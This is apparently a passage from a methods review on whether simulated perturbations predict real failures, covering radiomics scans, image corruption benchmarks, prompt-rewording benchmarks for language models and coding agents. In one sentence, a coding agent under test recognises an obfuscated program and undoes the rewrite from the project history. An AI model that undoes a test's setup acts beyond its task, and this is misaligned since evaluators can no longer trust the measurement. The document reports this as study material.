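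The 8 patients in the lower left cell are not evidence against the simulation. If the model misses a patient's tumour in 5% of the perturbed versions of a scan, that patient fails the 99% criterion, but the model will usually find the tumour in a single repeat scan.

The company has to keep each patient's two results together. If it recorded only the totals, it would know that 80 patients passed the simulation and that the model found 80 tumours on the repeat scans, which looks like perfect agreement. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, study what such totals leave open when a model classifies the same images with and without a disturbance. If $a$ of $n$ cases pass one test and $b$ pass the other, the number $k$ that pass both can be anything in the range

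$$\max(0,\,a+b-n)\;\le\;k\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

With 80 passes in each test, $k$ lies between 60 and 80, so the share of false assurance could be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

A single number for the agreement on individual cases is the error consistency, which Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, use to compare the mistakes of people and models. It corrects the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that chance alone would produce:

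$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In the table, the two tests agree on 84 of 100 patients. Two unrelated tests with the same totals would agree on about 68, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The error consistency is therefore 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. The model missed 60% of the tumours in the group that failed the simulated test and 10% in the group that passed, so the simulation does separate patients by risk, but not well enough for a hospital to assume that a patient who passes is safe.

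### Repeated scans of tumours

Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*, made this kind of comparison in radiomics, where researchers calculate many measurements, called features, from medical images and use them to predict outcomes such as how a tumour will respond to treatment. A model that relies on a feature that changes from one scan to the next will do badly on new patients. Researchers usually find these unstable features by scanning patients twice, which takes time and may expose patients to more radiation. Zwanenburg and colleagues tested whether perturbing a single scan would identify the same unstable features.

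The study used two groups of patients with repeated CT scans. In the first, 31 people with lung cancer had two scans within 15 minutes, on the same scanner with the same settings. In the second, 19 people with head and neck cancer had two scans within four days, with different settings. Their radiation exposure differed between the two scans by a factor of four on average. Doctors outlined each tumour, and the researchers calculated 4,032 features from the outlined area. Many of these features were the same basic measurement at different resolutions.

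They perturbed the scans in five ways:

- adding random noise, with a standard deviation estimated from the scan itself
- shifting the image by up to three quarters of a voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel
- rotating it by up to 13 degrees
- enlarging or shrinking the outlined volume by up to 28%
- randomly changing the edge of the outline.

The last two imitate disagreement between doctors about where a tumour ends. The researchers tested 18 single perturbations and combinations, each producing 27 to 40 versions of a scan.

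To measure stability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variation within patients to the variation between them. With $k$ measurements per patient, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_b-MS_w}{MS_b+(k-1)\,MS_w},$$

where $MS_b$ and $MS_w$ are the mean squares between and within patients from an analysis of variance. This estimates $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, the same ratio as the correlation between two runs on one input. A value of 1 means that repeated measurements agree completely. For lung height, with standard deviations of 10 mm between patients and 2 mm within them, the ICC is 100/104, or 0.96. The result depends on who the patients are. In a group whose lungs differ by only 5 mm, the same measurement error gives 25/29, or 0.86.

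Zwanenburg and colleagues called a feature robust only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its ICC was at or above 0.90. If the whole interval was below 0.90, the feature was not robust, and if the interval included 0.90, they left the question open. A false positive is a feature that is robust under perturbation but not on the repeated scans. All percentages in the table are shares of the 4,032 features.

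| | Lung cancer | Head and neck cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Robust on repeated scans | 57.3% | 14.4% |
| Not robust on repeated scans | 14.8% | 34.0% |
| Undecided on repeated scans | 27.9% | 51.6% |
| Robust under noise alone | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Robust under rotation and both outline changes | 33.3% | 16.8% |
| False positives under rotation and both outline changes | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Adding noise alone was nearly useless as a test. In the head and neck group, so many features passed that at least 31% of those must be false positives. The noise level came from the scans, so the test probably failed because two scans differ in more than noise.

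The four best combinations all shifted or rotated the image and changed both the volume and the edge of the outline. Their false positives made up 0.2% to 0.9% of features in the lung group and 1.7% to 1.9% in the head and neck group. Zwanenburg and colleagues conclude that any of the four can serve as an alternative to scanning patients twice.

This conclusion is reasonable for the lung group but less secure for the head and neck group. Someone who relies on a pass needs to know what share of passes are false. For the combination in the table, this share is under 1% in the lung group but about 11% in the head and neck group, close to the tenth in the invented example. The 11% may be too low, because over half of the head and neck features were undecided on the repeated scans and could not count as false positives. In a preprint of the same title, Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2018) applied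 a looser rule to the same data, accepting every feature with an estimated ICC of at least 0.90. Under the combination with the fewest false positives in the head and neck group, 30.7% of all features passed and 10.0% of all features were false positives, so about a third of the passes were false. The later figure of 11% is lower because the rule was stricter, not because the perturbations improved.

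The researchers also picked the best of 18 candidates using the same patients on whom they report the results, which makes the selected candidates look slightly better than they are. The same four did well in both groups, which offers some protection against this bias.

### When the repeated scans are an imperfect reference

The preprint cautions against treating repeated scans as the truth. Two scans of a patient may be too alike, because they often come from the same machine with the same settings, and one expert may outline the tumour in both. A feature can then look stable on repeated scans but unstable under perturbation, and the perturbation result may be the more accurate one. This could explain some of the gap in the lung group, where 57.3% of features were robust on repeated scans but only about a third were under the best combinations of perturbations.

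The reference is also uncertain, because two scans per patient give only a rough estimate of the ICC. Confidence intervals averaged 0.12 wide in the lung group and 0.35 wide in the head and neck group. An interval 0.35 wide might run from 0.62 to 0.97, which is too wide to tell a poor feature from an excellent one. When the simulation disagrees with the reference, the error may therefore be in the reference.

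Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing effectiveness of image perturbation and test retest imaging*, made the same comparison with MRI scans of 191 breast cancer patients, 71 of whom had repeated scans. The ICCs from the two methods had a correlation of 0.79, but perturbation gave the higher value for all but 143 of the 1,120 features. At a threshold of 0.9, 18 features passed both tests and 989 failed both. Almost all the others passed only under perturbation, so roughly 86% of the features that passed the simulation failed on the repeated scans.

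The researchers traced most of this to the outlines. They measured the overlap between two outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that do not overlap. It averaged 0.71 between the simulated outlines but 0.51 between the real ones, so the simulated changes were too small.

Zhang and colleagues then built models from the features that passed each test, to predict whether treatment would eliminate the cancer. At the 0.9 threshold, the two logistic regression models separated patients about equally well, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They take this as direct evidence that perturbation can replace repeated scanning. But with 74 test patients, the confidence intervals ran from 0.64 to 0.88, so the study could have missed a considerable difference. At the lower threshold of 0.75, predictions from the model built from the perturbation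 test were clearly less stable on real repeated scans, with an ICC of 0.75 compared with 0.87 for the other model.

### Synthetic and natural changes in photographs

For ordinary photographs, researchers have mainly compared rankings of models. The standard simulated test has been ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, to pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether models that do well on synthetic changes like these also do well on natural ones. They count a change as natural if the test photographs are unmodified. One example is ImageNetV2, a set of new pictures that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

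They evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so a good result on new photographs may only reflect high accuracy on the old ones. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f)-\beta\big(acc_1(f)\big),$$

where $acc_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $acc_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from the standard accuracy. They estimate $\beta$ from models without any special training for robustness, by fitting a straight line after transforming both accuracies to $\ln(x/(1-x))$.

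In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted test, but it dropped 14 percentage points while the first dropped 5. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. The first model's effective robustness is then +7 percentage points, and the second's is −4.

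Effective robustness alone does not make a training method worthwhile, because the method may lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that the method causes. On one set of video frames, models trained against deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 percentage points, but for one common network, such training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

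The link between synthetic and natural robustness was weak. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions (about 6% of the variance) and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. No single synthetic measure predicted natural robustness consistently, although some did better than others on particular shifts. Much more training data helped most on natural shifts, but not always. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

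A benchmark that averages many corruptions may use a poor selection of them. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped 40 corruptions by whether training on one protects a model against another. The six resulting categories include blurs, lighting changes and spatial transformations. They then built thousands of random selections of corruptions and calculated how well each predicted the accuracy drops of 21 models on five natural test sets.

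| Selection of corruptions | Average correlation with natural robustness |
|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 from each | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 0.716 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |

The selections in the first three rows all contain six corruptions, so the improvement comes from variety. Larger selections also did better, and selections dominated by a few categories did worse. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C had a higher correlation (0.857) than the largest balanced selections (0.785).

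These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, apparently mainly because Laugros and colleagues use a different measure, the plain drop in accuracy. Suppose three models have standard accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and lose 20, 18 and 16 points under corruption and 12, 11 and 10 points on new photographs. The two sets of drops correlate perfectly, but if ordinary models of the same accuracy lose just as much, none of the three has any effective robustness. Laugros and colleagues report that their models had comparable standard accuracies, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their study is therefore good evidence that a varied, balanced selection is better than a narrow one, but weak evidence that any selection predicts natural robustness beyond what accuracy already predicts.

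### What newer tests have changed

Since 2020, developers have moved from training on ImageNet to training on enormous collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how such models handle unfamiliar distortions, because a high score may mean that a model generalises well or that it saw the same corruptions in training. They created six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles that each show another picture, and tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, but scores on the new distortions still differed clearly between models.

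Whether a test should avoid distortions the model has already seen in training depends on the test's purpose. If a hospital's scanner adds noise that also occurs in the training scans, testing with that noise is still the right way to estimate the model's failure rate at that hospital. Li and colleagues' distortions are useful for finding out how a model copes with something new. But no camera produces a mosaic of other pictures, so doing well on such mosaics does not imply a low failure rate on any real stream of photographs.

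Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues were more optimistic than Taori and colleagues in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They applied the 15 corruptions to daytime scenes and compared the results with performance on real pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average performance under corruption correlated with performance on the real pictures at 0.759, and they concluded that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same argument from the same two datasets.

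The results for single corruptions do not support such a broad conclusion:

| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as artificial fog did, so a corruption's name doesn't reliably show which real condition it represents. The comparison uses raw performance, and better models tend to do better on both sets of pictures, which alone could produce much of the correlation of 0.759.

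Wei and colleagues looked at individual failures. They used two existing datasets made by displaying or printing 1,000 pictures and photographing them again under many camera and lighting conditions, 54 for screens and 162 for prints. They also applied 18 synthetic corruptions to the original files. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the pictures it had classified correctly by the average probability it gave the right answer under corruption, treating pictures with a low average as risky.

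| How the riskiest 20% of pictures are chosen | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under synthetic corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Average over a set of natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the original picture | 58% | 36% |

These figures are for the milder conditions, and choosing at random would find about 20%. Giving pictures the synthetic scores of other pictures in the same category made the method find fewer failures, so it does detect something specific to each picture.

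This is the best evidence so far that simulated variation can predict individual failures, though the gain over the model's plain confidence is only about nine points. The method also misses many failures. If a classifier failed on 100 of 1,000 printed pictures, testing the riskiest 200 would find 45 of those failures. The other 55 would be among the 800 pictures that looked safe, about 7% of them. The method is useful for deciding what to test first, but a picture with a good score still needs a real test if a mistake would be serious.

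For vision-language models, which answer questions about images, the evidence is thinner. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found them highly sensitive to corruptions that move or resample pixels. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. If the same holds for natural changes, standard accuracy would be a poor baseline for these models, making effective robustness harder to calculate. These tests show which simulated changes cause errors, but researchers still have to compare those errors with failures on real, unmodified images.

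### What to do when the check fails

If a simulation fails the check, the tester should start with the cases the simulation got wrong, such as the eight patients who passed the simulation but whose tumours the model then missed. Both scans of each patient are available, so a radiologist can look for what changed between them.

Sometimes the simulation leaves out a cause of variation. The radiomics result for noise alone shows how misleading a test can be when it leaves out most of the causes. Suppose six of the eight repeat scans show the patient's arm across the edge of the chest, which the simulation never includes. The company can measure how often this happens and add it to the simulation. It then needs a new group of patients for the next check, because the original eight failures can't fairly test a simulation that was extended to reproduce them.

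In other cases the simulation includes the right causes of variation but gets their sizes wrong, as with the outlines in the breast cancer study. Typically, the simulation ranks cases fairly well, but its changes are consistently smaller than the real ones. The remedy is to measure the size again, for example by asking several doctors to outline the same tumours. Enlarging every perturbation until the failure rates match is risky. If the missing cause is the patient's arm, extra noise can raise the simulated failure rate to the observed one while the simulated failures occur in different patients from the real ones. Only a comparison of individual failures would reveal this.

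A test that applies perturbations one at a time, like the benchmark of sensor faults, also misses failures that occur only when two causes combine. The scan-reading model might find a tumour after a slight tilt or a shallow breath alone but miss it after both. Ten causes make 45 pairs, too many to examine by hand. Sampling all the causes together, with the correlations measured in repeated scans, produces each combination about as often as it occurs in practice.

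Combining more kinds of variation does not always help. Zwanenburg and colleagues found that rotating and shifting an image together was no better than either alone, presumably because both imitate a change in the patient's position. Adding changes to the outline did help. In the head and neck group, rotation with random changes to the outline's edge gave 5.7% false positives, and changing the outlined volume as well reduced this to 1.8%. Laugros and colleagues' finding about categories of corruption also supports this, so a tester should first combine causes of variation that affect the data differently.

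Some differences cannot be reproduced by perturbing existing data. Darkening a daytime photograph does not add headlights or their reflections on a wet road, which may be why changes in brightness predicted performance at night so poorly. If the scan-reading model passes every check at the first hospital but fails at a second one with different patients, the company has to collect scans from the second hospital and others like it. Until then, the simulation can support claims about repeated scans at the first hospital, but not about other hospitals.

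## Applying the test to language models and coding agents

People word the same request to a language model in different ways, and the wording can change the answer, much as a patient's position can change the scan-reading model's output. A tester can reword each question at random and count how often the model answers incorrectly. Deciding which answers are wrong is harder than with scans, because replacing one word can change the question's meaning.

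### What counts as a perturbation of text or code

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change to a question if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. For program code, *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) requires the changed program to return the same values, raise the same errors and have the same visible effects for every input.

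| Change | Example | How it could alter the task |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "form" for "from" | the error can produce another real word |
| Formatting | extra spaces, or quotation marks around the question | layout can carry meaning in tables and code |
| Synonym | "crucial" for "imperative" | a technical term can lose its meaning |
| Sentence structure | active to passive | the new sentence can be ambiguous |
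| Renamed variable | "total" becomes "sum" | the new name may already have another use |
| Rewritten code | "if" and "else" branches swapped, condition negated | a mistake in the negation changes the program |

A reader barely notices most of these changes, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tran (2026) explains in *perturber* that a typing error can split a common word into several tokens that rarely occur together in the training data.

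Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so Mahmud and colleagues used existing tests to check whether their 14 kinds of code change preserved the program's behaviour. They applied each change wherever it fitted in three software projects and ran almost 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same result as before. This is good evidence, but only for behaviour that the tests examine. Ordinary text has no such tests, so researchers ask people or another language model whether the meaning has stayed the same.

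### How meaning changes unnoticed

Tran's *perturber* is a catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families, published as software so that different studies can define perturbations such as typos in the same way. To check the catalogue, Tran had the language model Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the original and perturbed texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. It judged that formatting changes always preserved the meaning, but that word-level changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, did so only 74% of the time. The average for all perturbations meant to preserve the meaning was 67%, compared with 15% for control perturbations designed to change the content.

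The check also caught two defects in the software, which Tran corrected but does not describe. Without the check, a tester would have counted the defects' effects as failures of the model.

The judge often rejected texts with an added emotional plea, for example, although the question itself was unchanged, so the 67% does not mean that a third of the perturbations are faulty. The judge also made the opposite mistake, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which asks for a reason instead of a name. The whole check used only six original texts.

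Even a few such errors matter. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and 2% of the rewrites change the right answer without anybody noticing. If the model is just as accurate on the rewritten questions, its correct answers to that 2% are scored as wrong, and its measured accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points. Many of the losses researchers report are no larger than this.

### Accuracy losses in Brittlebench

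Romanou and colleagues applied their perturbations to eight common benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. They tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models. A language model judged samples of every perturbation, and three experts labelled samples of the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all its crucial information.

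The table shows results for five of the models, in percentage points. Each figure is the loss under the most damaging perturbation in its group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors and other word changes | Characters added before and after | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
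| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline loss of about 21% matches the loss for the smallest Llama model under the most damaging kind of added characters. Typical losses are much smaller, and the worst result among several perturbations is partly due to chance. Combined perturbations did more damage, with some pairs lowering the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by up to about 45% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step raised its accuracy but reduced its average loss under word changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

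A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six public models in 63% of cases. Any change in the order counts, even a swap between two nearly equal models, so 63% is not the chance that two given models trade places.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of right and wrong answers into differences between questions and between wordings of the same question, as with repeated runs. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the public models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. For example, wording would account for half of the variance in a model with 80% accuracy if the model always got 64% of the questions right, always got 4% wrong, and got each of the other 32% right under half of the wordings.

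These shares are upper limits. The researchers ran each wording of a question only once, so any randomness between repeated runs counts as an effect of wording. The shares also depend on which perturbations the test includes, as they did in the study of creative prompts.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated the effect of vocabulary from that of grammar. They had a language model either replace words with synonyms or rearrange sentences, for example from active to passive, and tested 23 models on the altered text. Besides MMLU, they used SQuAD, where models answer questions from Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA, where answers about medical cases are scored against clinical guidelines. The table shows the agreement between the original and new model rankings as Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep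 their order minus the share that switch.

| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, sentence structure | Ranking agreement, synonyms | Ranking agreement, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that about three pairs switched order, and 0.87 means that about 16 did. Rankings therefore changed much less than the 63% in *Brittlebench* might suggest, although some models still moved several places. On SQuAD, one rose from 14th to 9th after the sentences were rearranged.

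Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language, but one of their own examples raises doubts about this. The correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow was "Hierarchy of needs", which the rewriting model changed to "Ladder of necessities" despite instructions to keep technical terms. The question tests whether somebody knows Maslow's term, which the rewritten answer no longer contains.

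Spoiled questions could also help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, where the correlation between model size and accuracy loss was 0.84. If the rewriting made 16% of the questions unanswerable and models had to guess among four options on those, a model with 86% accuracy would lose about 10 points and one with 39% accuracy would lose about 2. The two models with those accuracies lost 9.7 and 2.7 points. Some models in between lost more than this calculation predicts, so spoiled questions cannot be the whole explanation. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

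### Coding agents in rewritten programs

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it search files, edit code and run commands. Mahmud and colleagues tested whether agents can still fix a reported fault after rewriting the surrounding program without changing what it does. They used 16 configurations, one for each combination of four models, two agent programs (mini-SWE agent and OpenCode) and two benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro). The two benchmarks together contributed 54 tasks. Each configuration attempted each task from its benchmark 20 times in the original program and once in each of 20 randomly rewritten versions.

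The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of that benchmark's 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of this drop, so the average is a poor estimate of the change on any one task.

Even successful runs on SWE-bench Verified cost more in all eight configurations, by 4% to 23%. Some rewritten versions contained dead code with words from the fault report, and one agent that searched for those words was sidetracked by the false matches. Another agent attributed a failing test to a harmless rewrite and submitted a wrong fix.

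Mahmud and colleagues found that the ranking of the models by robustness changed with the agent program and the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost the fewest points of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2) but the most with OpenCode (5.5). MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. They conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, agent program and task.

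Some of this reshuffling is probably due to chance. If the variance between runs on the same task averages 0.05, the standard error is about 1.3 points for each mean loss on the 28 Verified tasks and about 1.9 points for the difference between two such losses. Chance could then explain MiniMax's change of 2.2 points, but it is unlikely to explain Qwen's change of 5.3. A company still cannot assume that a result from one agent program will hold for another.

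### Choosing a model and the number of wordings

Suppose a company scores two models under many wordings of the same test. Model A averages 72 with a standard deviation of 5 across wordings, and model B averages 70 with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the difference between them has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+1^2} \approx 5.1$, so for a single wording

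$$P(B > A) = \Phi\left(-\frac{2}{5.1}\right) \approx 0.35,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A leaderboard that uses one wording would put B first about a third of the time. Giving both models the same wording hardly helps, because B's score barely moves. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between the scores, B would win 32% of the time.

The better choice depends on who writes the prompts. If the company writes one prompt for all its users, it can try ten wordings and keep the best, which would score about 80 for A and 71.5 for B. If users write their own requests, A is still better on average, but it scores below 65 under about 8% of wordings, while B almost never does. A company that has promised a minimum quality may therefore prefer B.

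To estimate a model's average to within $m$ points with 95% confidence, the tester needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

wordings, where $s$ is the standard deviation across wordings. For a margin of one point, this is about 96 for A and 4 for B. Choosing between them is easier than measuring A precisely. With 18 wordings for each model, the chance that B comes out ahead drops to 5%.

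The tester does not know $s$ in advance. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating the score as a random quantity, estimating its mean and variance from random rewordings, and using these to calculate how many rewordings a reliable result requires. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of that number. If ten rewordings give a standard deviation of 5, the 95% confidence interval for $s$ runs from 3.4 to 9.1, and the number of rewordings needed for a margin of one point could be from about 45 to 320.

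When answers also vary between runs, using a new wording for each run is better than repeating an old one, just as testing more patients is better than adding perturbations of the same scans. Mahmud and colleagues ran each rewritten program only once for this reason.

### Does robustness follow from competence?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, question whether robustness deserves so much separate attention, arguing that a model that has mastered a task gives the same answer however the task is presented. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that varied the wording, the examples in the prompt, the temperature and added noise. An example counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed.

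Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across models and datasets. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95% to 97% accuracy, and their answers never changed for 81% to 94% of the reviews. Both figures were lower on harder datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect robustness to improve on its own as models improve, and think researchers could put less effort into measuring it.

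They also compared their results with a chance baseline, which assumes that a model has the same probability of success on every question. At 90% accuracy, all 24 answers would be correct for only $0.9^{24}$, or 8%, of the questions. Real models did much better, but the baseline is a weak comparison. A model that always gets the same 90% of questions right, and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, is perfectly consistent. Beating the baseline therefore shows mainly that some questions are easier than others.

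Romanou and colleagues treat robustness as a separate property that average accuracy does not reveal. GPT-5 had high accuracy on the original questions but lost more than Qwen3 32B under three of the four groups of perturbations. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report exceptions to the link between accuracy and robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of the same model family differed by one point in accuracy, but one was robust on 78% of the examples and the other on 56%.

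The results conflict partly because the measures differ. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60%, which gives a total variance of 0.24, and wording accounts for 0.06 of it, or a quarter. A better model with 95% accuracy has a total variance of 0.0475. If wording accounts for 0.024 of that, its share is about half, even though the model's answers vary much less with the wording. The better model would get a worse brittleness score on *Brittlebench* but would probably rate as more robust on the consistency measure.

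The studies also make different comparisons. Across tasks that range from easy to very hard, competence predicts stability well. But a company choosing a model usually compares several that do about equally well on one task, and in that case the evidence favours measuring robustness directly. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test commercial models whose weights are secret, so their results are weakest for the models that many companies use.

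### Questions that a model always gets wrong

A model can look stable because it fails consistently. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam, 2026), Sadrieh calculates the variance of the score across wordings for each question. This variance is zero if the model is wrong under every wording, just as it is if the model is always right.

Sadrieh's remedy is to average the variance only over solvable questions, those that the model gets right under at least one wording. Suppose two models answer 100 questions:

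| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Always right | 30 | 88 |
| Right under half of the wordings | 10 | 12 |
| Average variance, all questions | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Average variance, solvable questions | 0.063 | 0.030 |

C seems slightly more stable than D over all questions, but about half as stable on the questions that each can solve. Counting only solvable questions works less well for multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right under at least one of ten wordings, and the question would then count as solvable even though the model does not know the answer.

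Averages over a whole dataset can also hide instability. If one wording works only for the first of two questions and another works only for the second, both wordings score 50%, yet whether each question is answered correctly depends entirely on the wording. Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst wording for each question with the gap for the whole dataset. On average, 54% of the gap for individual questions came from wordings that suited some questions better than others. Selecting the best wording for the whole dataset would not remove this part. Tran found a similar effect with easily confused words, such as "off" for "of". About fifty of 1,172 answers changed on each model, but average accuracy hardly changed because newly correct answers offset most of the new errors.

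Sadrieh also tried to reduce the instability through training. When a model learns from several wordings of the same example, training computes a separate adjustment to the model's parameters for each wording. For 57% of the parameters in one model, the adjustments for at least two wordings were in opposite directions. Sadrieh's two methods choose the dominant direction for each parameter and average only the adjustments in that direction. In the two models where training could change all the parameters, this nearly halved the variance per question with little loss of accuracy. Both models were small, with about a billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

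### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then receive a billion after deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test request produces a specified harmful output. The highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests, and they extrapolate this growth to forecast the risk in a larger deployment. Multilevel splitting instead searches step by step for the failures themselves.

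The probabilities can be far too small to estimate by counting. But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a tester with access to these can multiply them to find the probability of a particular output. If $p_n$ is the highest probability expected among $n$ requests, the forecast extends a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln p_n) \approx c - k\ln n,$$

where the tester estimates $c$ and $k$ from the riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the highest probability is about $10^{-9}$ among 100 requests and $10^{-6}$ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-4}$ for 10,000 requests, about 0.2% for 100,000 and about 1.7% for a million. A test that ran the 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

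Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. But the forecast depends heavily on a few extreme requests. If the highest probability among the 1,000 test requests had been $10^{-7}$, the forecast for a million requests would be about 0.05%, roughly thirty times lower. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so the forecast could be wrong for a new group of users with different aims.

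### Do generated wordings resemble what people write?

The limited evidence suggests that these tests can either underestimate or overestimate how often real users' wordings cause errors. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases written by GPT-4o had little effect on most models' performance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make questions easier by standardising their language. If so, the test underestimates how often real users' wordings cause errors. Synonyms such as "Ladder of necessities" lead to overestimates, because they cause errors that hardly any real request would.

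Programmers rename variables and reorder conditions, but they do not usually scatter words from a fault report through unused code. The agents' behaviour also suggests that some of the rewrites looked unnatural. One agent recognised that somebody had obscured the program, found the change in the project's history and undid it. Mahmud and colleagues limited the amount of misleading dead code because agents often reset the whole program when there was too much. They call the losses they measured lower bounds, since a search for harmful rewrites could do more damage. That is right for deliberate attacks, but ordinary differences between programs may do less damage.

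The checks described here test whether a rewording keeps its meaning, but they don't measure how often a person would write it. A company could measure this in much the same way that the hospital measures repeat scans. It could describe 40 tasks to 50 people without showing them an example request, ask each person to write a request for every task, and compare the model's error rate on these 2,000 requests with its error rate on generated ones. It should also check whether the same tasks cause errors in both sets. The 2,000 results are not independent, because requests from the same person share a style and requests for the same task share a difficulty, so the error bars have to account for both.

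Some of the 50 people would leave out information the model needs. By the usual definition, an incomplete request is not a perturbation of a complete one, because the right response may now be a clarifying question. The company should score these requests separately instead of discarding them, since its customers will send them too.

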